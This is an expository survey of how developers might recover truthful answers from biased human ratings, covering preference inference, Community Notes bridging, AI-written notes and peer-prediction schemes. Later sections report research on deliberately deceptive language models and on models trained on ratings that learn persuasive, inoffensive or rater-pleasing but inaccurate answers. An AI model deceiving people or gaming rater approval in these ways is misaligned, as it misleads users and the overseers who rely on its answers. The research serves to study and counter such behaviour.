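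Hong and colleagues assume that a perfect model of the person would be enough to determine her values, so their result doesn't cover cases where ambiguity would remain even with such a model. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large language model but haven't tested the idea.

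### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When two explanations fit the verdicts equally well, choosing the simpler one, as scientists often do, may not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her errors and biases. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

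Any reward function can explain any behaviour if we assume a strange enough planner, the process that turns a person's goals into actions. A founder who rejects all bad news might want accurate answers but be unable to believe bad news, or she might want comfort and be good at getting it. She might also want nothing and click out of habit, or want to make those exact clicks for their own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The last two explanations are close to the shortest possible, because any explanation has to describe her behaviour and these add almost nothing to that description. Reversing both parts of an explanation also adds very little to its length. A founder who wants true answers and pursues them fairly well behaves exactly like one who wants false answers and pursues them equally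 badly, but a developer who believed the second explanation would train the model to lie.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the proofs require a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that people's judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

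The third premise holds even if two developers begin with different assumptions and interpret the same verdicts differently. Each developer would reach their own conclusion whether or not the raters were biased, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. A follow-up forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability. In physics this is harmless, because either theory can be used to make the predictions. But a developer has to act on one of the explanations, and the right training depends on which one is true.

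People do judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One useful assumption would be that founders generally want to know how long their money will last. This is plausible, but agreement alone doesn't make such assumptions correct. People who share a wish may also agree that anyone who contradicts it is being unreasonable.

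### Disagreement among raters

The 60% example used one verdict per answer, so it's easy to imagine unbiased raters who fit the data. Collecting more verdicts per answer can rule out some of these raters. If 100 raters judge the same answer and 60 accept it, they can't all be perfect judges. But they may still be unbiased, because a business partner may have misinformed some of them and not others.

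A developer can also ask raters to judge both a statement and its opposite, such as "the equipment is leased" and "the equipment is not leased". If raters accept a share *u* of true statements and *v* of false ones, the two approval rates add up to *u* + *v*, however often each statement is true. The total would be 1 for perfect raters and 0.75 for the raters in the 60% example. The lower total would show that those raters reject some truths, but they might be doing so out of honest caution.

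This check misses a rater who always accepts the more comforting statement in each pair. She accepts exactly one, so her total is 1, like a perfect rater's. Comparisons are usually collected by asking raters to choose the better of two answers, which forces every rater's total to 1 and hides even the faults that this check could find.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference. An even split between two answers could mean that every rater chose at random, that half firmly prefer each answer, or that nobody had a preference but the form required a choice. Letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference, and asking the same rater twice reveals how much of the disagreement is firm. If half the raters firmly prefer each answer, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, but no rater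 changes her answer when asked again. If they all choose at random, two different raters still disagree 50% of the time, and each rater also changes her own answer 50% of the time.

Consistently rejecting an answer isn't evidence of a motive, however. A founder whose partner misinformed her about the lease may reject "nine months" as consistently as one who dreads the news. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need to compare raters who want different things, and assume they know the same things. A company's buyer and its founder have opposite hopes for its finances, but the founder has also spent years with the accounts, so either difference could explain why their ratings differ.

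If raters share a bias, such as the effect of stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, adding more raters helps little, because correlated errors reduce the effective sample size. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, 1,000 raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 estimate an average about as precisely as ten independent raters, and a million would hardly do better.

### Prior knowledge and checked answers

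Real learners usually have more information than the verdicts. A language model has read a lot about accounting before anyone rates its answers, and a developer may know from other tests that the model reads such accounts correctly 80% of the time. If raters accept no false answers, an approval rate of 60% implies that they accept three quarters of the true ones. The developer needs the test result to work this out. With only the verdicts, a developer who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand would still think so after a million of them.

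Prior knowledge can be used this way only if it does not depend on the raters' wishes. If the 80% came from earlier raters who also disliked bad news, it would be too low. Even a model that has learned the truth from the text it was trained on may then be trained to say what raters will accept, becoming what researchers call a human simulator.

The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to check some answers. If the developer looked up the contracts behind a random sample of rejected answers and found that half the answers were true, that would rule out perfect raters. The developer could extend this result to answers that nobody can check only by assuming that raters treat both kinds alike.

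*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar approach on simulated people in simple navigation tasks. In one version, the program learned each person's biases from tasks where it knew what the person wanted, then used those biases to infer what the person wanted in other tasks. In another, it assumed only that each person's choices were close to the best ones. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that made this learning possible planned imprecisely, and its errors reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

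Better networks might solve that problem, but both versions assume that people have the same biases across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas. A founder may accept bad news about a sum that anyone can check but still reject bad news about whether customers will want her product.

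## Comparing raters who hold opposed views

People with different outlooks find different answers inconvenient. The founder hopes that her money will last eighteen months, but someone who wants to buy her company cheaply would rather hear nine. The facts, such as whether the equipment is leased, are the same for both of them, so an answer that both accept probably didn't succeed by suiting one side's wishes. Researchers call it bridging to rank items by the approval they get from people who usually disagree.

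Most of the evidence about bridging comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

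### How the formula scores a note

The system codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the model at its core:

predicted rating = μ + *h* + *i* + *f* × *g*

Here μ is the overall mean, *h* is the rater's leniency, *i* is the note's helpfulness, and *f* and *g* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product *f* × *g* is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system gets no information about anyone's politics. It fits all the values together so that its predictions are close to the actual ratings, and raters who judge the same notes alike get similar values of *f*. X shows a note if its *i* reaches 0.40.

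Suppose buyers have a viewpoint of +1, founders have a viewpoint of −1, and the general mean and everyone's leniency are zero. If buyers rate a note 0.9 on average and founders rate it 0.1, its helpfulness is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0.4, because 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If both groups rate a note 0.2, its helpfulness is 0.2 and its viewpoint is 0.

This calculation prevents a large camp from outvoting a small one. With 95 buyers and five founders, the plain average for the first note is 0.86, but the bridging formula still gives it 0.5. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that until the end of February 2022, X showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. Under that rule, the buyers alone could have got the note published.

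The divisive note's helpfulness of 0.5 would pass the threshold only because the example sets the general mean to zero. With a mean of 0.2, its helpfulness would drop to 0.3, while a note that both camps rated 0.9 would still score 0.7. The real system has other safeguards. Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that it penalizes large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. The note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

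### What agreement and disagreement reveal

If "nine months" is true, founders may reject it because it is inconvenient. If it is false, buyers may accept it because they want it to be true. Both cases can produce ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, and the formula then gives the answer the same helpfulness and viewpoint. The formula shows that the answer divides the two camps, but not which camp is right.

A truth that is inconvenient to everyone is even harder to recognise. If the founder and her existing investors all hope for eighteen months, they may all rate "nine months" 0.2, just as they would rate an arithmetic mistake. The viewpoint term is then zero, so the developer can't tell from the scores that wishes affected the ratings.

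Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much evidence each pattern of verdicts provides about whether an answer is true. Suppose founders accept 30% of the true answers they find unwelcome and 5% of the false ones. Buyers, who welcome the same answers, accept 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Suppose also that half of the answers are true and that neither person's verdict influences the other's.

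| Verdicts on "nine months" | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Buyer and founder both accept | 88% |
| Buyer accepts, founder rejects | 47% |
| Buyer and founder both reject | 16% |

When both raters accept the answer, most of the evidence comes from the founder, because she is approving something she didn't want to hear. When she rejects it and the other rater accepts it, as expected, the developer learns little. When both reject it, the chance that it is true is 16%, but only if the two raters want different things. If the second rater is an investor with the same hopes and habits as the founder, that chance is 35%.

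These rates are invented, but they show why bridging is better at finding answers to trust than at explaining rejections. People with opposed outlooks usually also start from different beliefs, so a large viewpoint term doesn't prove that wishes caused the split. Tappin and colleagues raised this objection against earlier experiments.

### The accuracy of displayed notes

The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate, at least on one well-studied subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, cites a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

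But many accurate notes never appear. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that found 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. They conclude that bridging may neglect claims that people can check but still argue about. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, the news-rating company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X carried no note (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

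These findings are compatible. Suppose volunteers propose 1,000 notes, of which 800 are accurate, and X displays 26% of the accurate notes and 2% of the inaccurate ones. It then displays 208 accurate notes and four inaccurate ones, so 98% of displayed notes are accurate. But 592 of the 788 notes it withholds are also accurate, so a developer who treated every withheld note as inaccurate would be wrong about 75% of them.

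*Fact-check?* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using an AI model as the judge. It examined 19,042 posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Much of this difference arose before anyone rated a note, because volunteers were 2.5 times as likely to write a critical note on a post that Grok judged false. Once a post had such a note, X was 1.8 times as likely to display one if Grok judged the post false. Grok can be wrong, and a note on a true post isn't necessarily a mistake. About 37% of the notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details without disputing the main claim.

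It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from bridging itself. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after X replaced its majority rule. They asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8. The difference was not statistically significant, and the evaluators judged whether the notes were helpful, not whether they were true.

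### Rewarding raters for agreeing

Bridging relies on raters to express their disagreements, but in September 2022 X introduced a score that gave them a reason not to. The score, called Rating Impact, rises when a volunteer's rating matches the final verdict on a note and falls when it doesn't. New volunteers need a high enough score before they can write notes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues reran the scoring code on ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, ratings correlated less with how well the rater's viewpoint matched the note's (0.53, down from 0.79).

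Perhaps these raters simply became fairer. But some of the evidence suggests that they were conforming. Volunteers who had been active before the change shifted more than newcomers did. Minority raters also moved away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The share of posts whose first note eventually earned a "helpful" verdict rose from 6% to 13% on controversial topics but from 6% to 20% on other topics. (Both rose partly because X loosened its standard for helpfulness at about the same time.)

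The new score can't explain the whole trend, because Bertani and colleagues found that raters' estimated viewpoints started becoming less sharply divided in March 2022, just after bridging began and half a year before Rating Impact was introduced. Neither study was a controlled experiment, and the number of volunteers was growing throughout.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also model how conformity would affect the scores, assuming that a rater reports a weighted average of her own opinion and the verdict she expects. Suppose both weights are one half. Buyers privately rate "nine months" at 0.9 and founders at 0.1, but everyone expects a verdict of 0.9. The buyers report 0.9 and the founders 0.5, so the answer's helpfulness is 0.7. If everyone expects 0.1 instead, the buyers report 0.5 and the founders 0.1, so its helpfulness is 0.3. The answer can therefore be published or withheld depending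 on what raters expect, even if their private opinions stay the same.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if raters report their opinions honestly, the formula recovers each note's helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. Their proof defines helpfulness by raters' private judgments, so if everyone privately rejects an inconvenient truth, the formula will accurately show that they find it unhelpful.

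The proposed remedy weights raters by consistency instead of agreement. It first fits the usual formula and measures how far each rater's ratings fall from the predictions. It then fits the formula again, weighting each rater by one divided by her average squared error. Someone who typically misses the prediction by 0.2 therefore counts four times as much as someone who typically misses it by 0.4. A rater who always disagrees with the majority can keep her influence if the formula can predict her disagreement from her viewpoint.

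On X's data, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 6% and the median error by 28%, but nobody checked the resulting verdicts against the facts. The method removes a reason to hide dissent, but it could also give more weight to a founder who rejects every piece of bad news, because her ratings are highly predictable.

### A second line of division

X's formula places everyone on a single line, which mostly separates left from right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one line is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million raters. A second line improved predictions of held-back ratings, and a third added almost nothing. They also estimated raters' viewpoints without using any notes about COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine, then predicted how the same people rated those notes. The second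 line improved these predictions more than the first did.

They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They inferred this from where the topics lie, without measuring trust directly, and part of the division may reflect region or language.

With only one line, the formula can miss a sharp disagreement between raters. Suppose people who trust institutions rate a note about vaccines 0.9, people who distrust them rate it 0.1, and the left and the right each contain equal numbers of both. Each side rates the note 0.5 on average, so the formula gives it a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of zero, as if everyone found it mediocre. Adding a second line for trust in institutions would show the disagreement, but the note's helpfulness would still be 0.5.

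The real notes follow this pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes had low helpfulness under both versions of the formula, so adding the second line wouldn't get them published under the current rule. Some may also deserve their low scores. But the second line does show that one group of raters supports them.

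The result means that raters who disagree about politics may not disagree about the claim a developer is testing. Left-wing and right-wing founders presumably fear bankruptcy equally, so comparing their ratings would reveal nothing about "nine months", however much they disagreed about immigration. The developer has to know what raters might want to be true about a claim, and find raters who want opposite things.

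### Notes that never get a verdict

Most notes end up neither accepted nor rejected. X publishes about one in ten, and many of the others keep the status "Needs More Ratings" until the system stops reviewing them. That status can mean that raters are divided or that too few of them saw the note.

The second possibility follows from the penalty on helpfulness. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero. After adjustment for leniency and viewpoint, a note with *k* ratings therefore needs an average of at least

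0.40 × (1 + 9/*k*)

That is 0.76 for a note with ten ratings and 0.44 for one with a hundred. The penalty makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also holds back good notes that attract little attention. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had no verdict and met every requirement of the core model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them had averages high enough to pass with more ratings of the same kind. Many will never get them, since 44% of those at least 180 days old had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

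The shortage is worst where there are few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes written in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if it has at least as much support as several notes X has already published, and no more opposition. The rule compares eight measures, including the weight of support and opposition on each side and the number of strongly partisan raters. In a replay of 857,256 notes, it matched 75% of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. A separate sample of raters judged the additions about as favourably as the notes that only X's rule published. The rule would help notes that too few people rated, but it would do little for a true note that one camp had firmly rejected, because that opposition would still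 count against the note.

### Training a model on the helpfulness term

Bridging could also supply the reward for training a language model. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note. A program would then calculate the helpfulness term from those predicted ratings, and the language model would learn to write notes that score highly on it.

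This would remove the incentive that ordinary training creates to tell the larger camp what it wants to hear. If 95% of raters are buyers and the rest are founders, a reward based on average approval favours an answer that buyers rate 0.9 and founders rate 0.1 over one that both rate 0.7. The helpfulness term gives the first answer 0.5 and the second 0.7, so the model would earn more for the second.

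A model could still earn a high reward by leaving out whatever either camp dislikes. Suppose buyers rate a plain "nine months" 0.9 and founders rate it 0.3, while both camps rate "it depends on the terms of the equipment payments" 0.7. The vague answer averages 0.7 and the plain one 0.6. If the model starts out giving each answer half the time, training with a tilt of 10 makes it give the vague one 73% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that notes could converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest also rewarding models for trying new styles and lines of research. They also warn that a model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, which is a risk whenever raters can find a note helpful without it being accurate.

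X has tried something close to the proposal. Since September 2025 it has let AI programs propose notes, although human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues describe the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, which uses a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. They say the training draws on what people previously found helpful, but they don't say that the reward is the helpfulness term.

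Even apart from its training, the program strongly favors notes that raters are likely to approve of. Two models each draft up to three notes, and another model picks the draft from each that raters seem most likely to find helpful. Other models then discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, the program monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but an accurate note that offends its first few readers may be deleted before anyone else can judge it.

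The Community Writer's results are impressive by the system's own measure. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a separate field test in which raters on the left, on the right and in the middle all rated AI-written notes more favourably than human ones. Both results show that models can write notes with broad appeal, but they don't show whether these notes are more accurate, or whether the models avoid truths that one side would reject.

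In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites in response to volunteers' ratings and written suggestions. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, describing the feature as "continuous learning from community feedback". In a written suggestion, volunteers can explain what is wrong with a note, which gives the model something to check that a rating alone does not.

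In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note. In 285 revisions with enough data to compare, helpfulness rose most when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. Even so, X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, partly because few volunteers took part.

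A chatbot's answers would be harder to score this way, because usually only one person sees each answer. Li and colleagues' reward model could predict how a buyer would have rated the answer the founder received. But unless someone gave the model the lease, it would predict the rating of a buyer who didn't know whether nine months was right.

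## Scoring raters against one another without ground truth

Some founders know that "nine months" is right and press thumbs-down anyway. They might stop if a developer paid them to say what they believe, but the developer can't see their beliefs and may be unable to check the answer. Peer prediction gets around this by scoring each rater's report on how well it helps predict other raters' reports, without using ground truth.

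### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Rewarding raters for agreeing with one another, as X's Rating Impact score in effect does, gives them a reason to hide unusual opinions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one satisfies 85% of users and a poor one 45%. After a bad experience, a rater should think that the product is probably poor, but that the next user still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. She is therefore more likely to match the next report if she falsely says she was satisfied.

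Their scheme uses her report to forecast whether another rater will report being satisfied. A computer calculates the chance from these rates, and it is 54% if she reports a bad experience and 71% if she reports a good one. The computer pays her the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the other rater actually reports. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected payment is highest when the forecast matches what the person believes. She can expect −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the comparison.

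Miller and colleagues also suggest multiplying the payments to outweigh a rater's conflict of interest. At $20 a point, lying costs this rater more than a dollar on average, so she will tell the truth even if she would give up a dollar to avoid reporting bad news. The same incentive could work on a founder who believes the answer "nine months" but would rather reject it.

Honesty gives a rater the best score only if the other raters are honest too. If everyone else always reports being satisfied, she does best by doing the same, and each rater then scores −0.34. That is better than the average of −0.63 they would get if they all told the truth.

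The scheme also fails if a rater knows something about the other raters that the computer doesn't. Miller and colleagues give the example of an employee who has his own view of a project and a hunch about what his boss thinks. If he is scored against the boss, no scoring rule can get him to report only his own view, so he partly becomes a yes-man. A founder who has noticed that other founders never accept bad news about leases is in a similar position.

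### Answers that are more popular than expected

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, doesn't require a computer that knows the rates. It asks each rater for her own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. It scores the prediction for accuracy, and the answer by

log(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

Suppose 40% of raters call "nine months" true, but the raters' average prediction was 25%. Calling it true then scores log(40/25), or 0.47, and calling it false scores log(60/75), or −0.22. In theory, a rater does best by answering honestly if the others do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the original version needs infinitely many raters to guarantee this, but later versions work with as few as three.

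The same comparison can also be used to decide which answer to believe. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. This rule accepts "nine months", which a majority vote would reject by 60% to 40%, because its 40% share of the vote is higher than the 25% people predicted.

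To see why this might work, suppose that 40% of raters would call the answer true if it were true, and 10% would if it were false. The raters know both rates but not which case they are in, so they predict a share between 10% and 40%. The actual share is therefore higher than they predicted if the answer is true and lower if it is false. An average prediction of 25% is consistent with raters initially giving the answer a 43% chance of being true. By Bayes' rule, those who call it true should then predict that 33% of raters will call it true, while those who call it false should predict 20%.

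The rule can therefore select a correct answer that only some people know and that they expect others to reject. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and thought almost everyone would agree. Those who said no, presumably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. "Yes" got the most votes, but fewer than people had predicted, so the rule selected "no".

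Asking raters how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions to which two thirds of people answer yes. On both, those who say yes are 67% confident and those who say no are 83% confident, yet the correct answer is no to one and yes to the other. In their model, people expect 81% to say yes to the question whose answer is no, and 42% to say yes to the other, so the rule gets both right. Predictions can therefore separate cases in which the votes are identical. This assumes that people know how others would vote in each case.

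In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and made 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also helped with art prices, where voting amplifies people's caution. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The remaining questions asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant. Few people would have cared much which answer was right, so the tests show that the rule can correct for widespread ignorance. They don't show whether it can correct for denial.

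Raters who care about the outcome could also manipulate the rule. If the 60% who reject "nine months" pretended to expect 50% of raters to accept it, instead of 20%, the average prediction would rise to 43% and the rule would choose "false". Prelec and colleagues recommend using the Bayesian Truth Serum on controversial topics because it pays people to predict accurately.

### Hidden beliefs and distorted beliefs

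Peer prediction rewards raters for reporting what they privately believe, so it can help only if their beliefs are more accurate than their verdicts. Suppose "nine months" is the correct answer and 40 of 100 founders believe it, but 30 of those 40 reject it because they don't want to hear it. A large enough payment could persuade those 30 to answer honestly, which would raise the share of founders who accept it from 10% to 40%.

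Now suppose the 30 founders have convinced themselves, through motivated reasoning, that their companies bought the equipment. They already report what they believe, so paying them to be honest leaves the share at 10%. Payment also wouldn't change the answer of a founder whose partner misinformed her about the lease.

The surprisingly popular rule can work even if some raters lie. If half of the people who believe the answer deny it, the shares who call it true fall from 40% and 10% to 20% and 5%. Raters who foresee this will predict a share between 5% and 20%, and the rule will still choose correctly. But if they overlook their colleagues' reluctance and predict 25%, the actual share of 20% will fall below their prediction, and the rule will reject a true answer.

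Wishful thinking is more dangerous because it can also produce a surprisingly large minority. If 40% of founders talk themselves into "eighteen months" and people predicted only 25%, the rule will select the comforting but false answer. The numbers are the same as in the example where it selected the true answer. The rule gives the same result whether the unexpected supporters of an answer know something or merely hope it is true.

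### Scoring language models against one another

Peer prediction needs several reports on the same question, which a chatbot's users rarely supply. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use language models instead. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to write its exact answer, first without and then with a second participant's answer to read. The second participant earns

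log Pr(other's answer, given this answer) − log Pr(other's answer)

added up over all the other participants and all the experts. If reading an answer raises the expert's probability for another participant's answer from 10% to 20%, it earns 0.69. If reading it lowers the probability to 5%, it loses 0.69. The expert doesn't judge which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, while someone who gets it wrong is little help in predicting the correct solution.

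Their first theorem assumes that all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every combination of answers the participants might privately reach. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so no model can expect to gain by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff for anyone. The proof uses the fact that the expected score measures how much information one private answer carries about another. Changing an answer by a fixed rule can't add information, but it can leave the amount unchanged. If every participant swapped "nine" and "eighteen" and the expert knew it, they would all score as well as if they had been honest.

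Real models have different priors. The second theorem allows for this if the priors are independent draws from one population and don't vary too much. It uses two limits: *I*₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be associated, and *L*₀ limits how far two models can differ in the probability they give an answer, measured as the logarithm of the ratio. With *K* possible answers, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

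(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + *K*/δ)

Here ε is the most a model can expect to gain by deviating, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the two limits add up to 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 5% and there are two possible answers, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. The proof refers to a term with ε² in place of ε, which would make these numbers much larger. The guarantee also covers a variant that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so it tests whether the method works without the guarantee.

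In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used peer prediction to score answers to questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. The participants were four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet the method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result.

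The method also helped to identify deceptive models much larger than the expert. Models that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror has to rely on witnesses, so the weak juror is helped more by an honest witness and harmed more by a dishonest one.

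Other tests were less favourable:

- When half or more of the four participants were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert coped better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.
- Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Direct grading by a model of that size achieved 0.24.
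- Across subjects, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

A developer would therefore have to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. Such testing is easiest in subjects such as mathematics, where developers least need the method.

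Most of the deceptive participants were models that had been told to lie, so they resemble raters who know an answer is true and reject it anyway. A model that has learned from founders' verdicts to say "eighteen months" is a harder case, because if all the participants learned from similar verdicts, they will tend to make the same mistake, and each mistaken answer will help the expert predict the others. Qiu and colleagues tested one model that had become misleading through reinforcement learning and found the same pattern as with the models told to lie. But that model came from Wen and colleagues' experiment, whose training code had serious bugs, and the honest models in the comparison hadn't gone through that training.

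### Agreement on something other than truth

People can also predict one another's reports by relying on a shared signal that has nothing to do with truth. Gao and colleagues give the example of students grading each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, and careful graders may still disagree, whereas counting grammatical errors is quick and gives everyone much the same result. If the students expect each other to grade on grammar, each earns more by doing so too.

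Raters could also coordinate on whether an answer is welcome. Suppose that half of the answers are true, half are welcome, and the two properties are unrelated. Raters who check an answer judge it correctly 80% of the time, so two of them agree 68% of the time. Several peer-prediction schemes reward agreement above the chance rate, which is 50% here, so these raters earn 0.18 points per answer on average. If they instead accept every welcome answer and reject the rest, they always agree and earn 0.50. Even raters who don't mind unwelcome answers have an incentive to reject them if they expect the others to do so.

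Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider every scheme that pays raters based only on their reports, works for any group of three or more, and doesn't require knowing how the raters' signals are distributed. For any such scheme, there are situations in which honest reporting isn't the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. If checking takes effort and the shortcut takes none, there are situations in which every rater earns more from the shortcut. The proof takes two kinds of signal and supposes that the shortcut is whichever one pays at least as well as the other. Payments depend only on the reports, so the scheme can't pay differently according to which signal the raters used.

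The theorem shows only that raters could coordinate in this way. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they colluded.

Their own solution is to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator's and pay a flat rate for the rest. This needs less checking than adding the same spot checks to peer prediction. Suppose that checking an answer takes a rater effort worth 0.06 points, and that a spot check pays her for agreeing with a perfect evaluator more often than chance. Honest raters earn 0.30 per spot check, and raters who judge by whether an answer is welcome earn nothing. With flat pay for the rest, honesty is worthwhile if the developer checks 20% of answers. With peer prediction for the rest, the checks must also outweigh the extra 0.32 that raters earn by coordinating, and honesty becomes the better-paid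 equilibrium only if the developer checks at least 61%.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, try to solve the problem without a trusted evaluator. They assume that well-informed people know what less-informed people believe. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. An expert knows it is Maine but also knows that others will say Florida, so she might say Florida to match them. Their schemes ask for both her own answer and the answer that someone who knew less or made less effort would give, and pay more for information that is harder to obtain.

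The main idea is to pay raters only for what their reports add to the shortcut. A developer could ask raters whether an answer is true and whether people would want to hear it, then measure chance agreement separately for welcome and unwelcome answers. Raters who reject every unwelcome answer would always agree about those answers, but their expected chance agreement would also be 100%, so they would earn nothing. Honest raters would still earn 0.18. For written reviews, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how one person's text predicts another's, and removes the effect of the shortcut without asking raters for anything extra.

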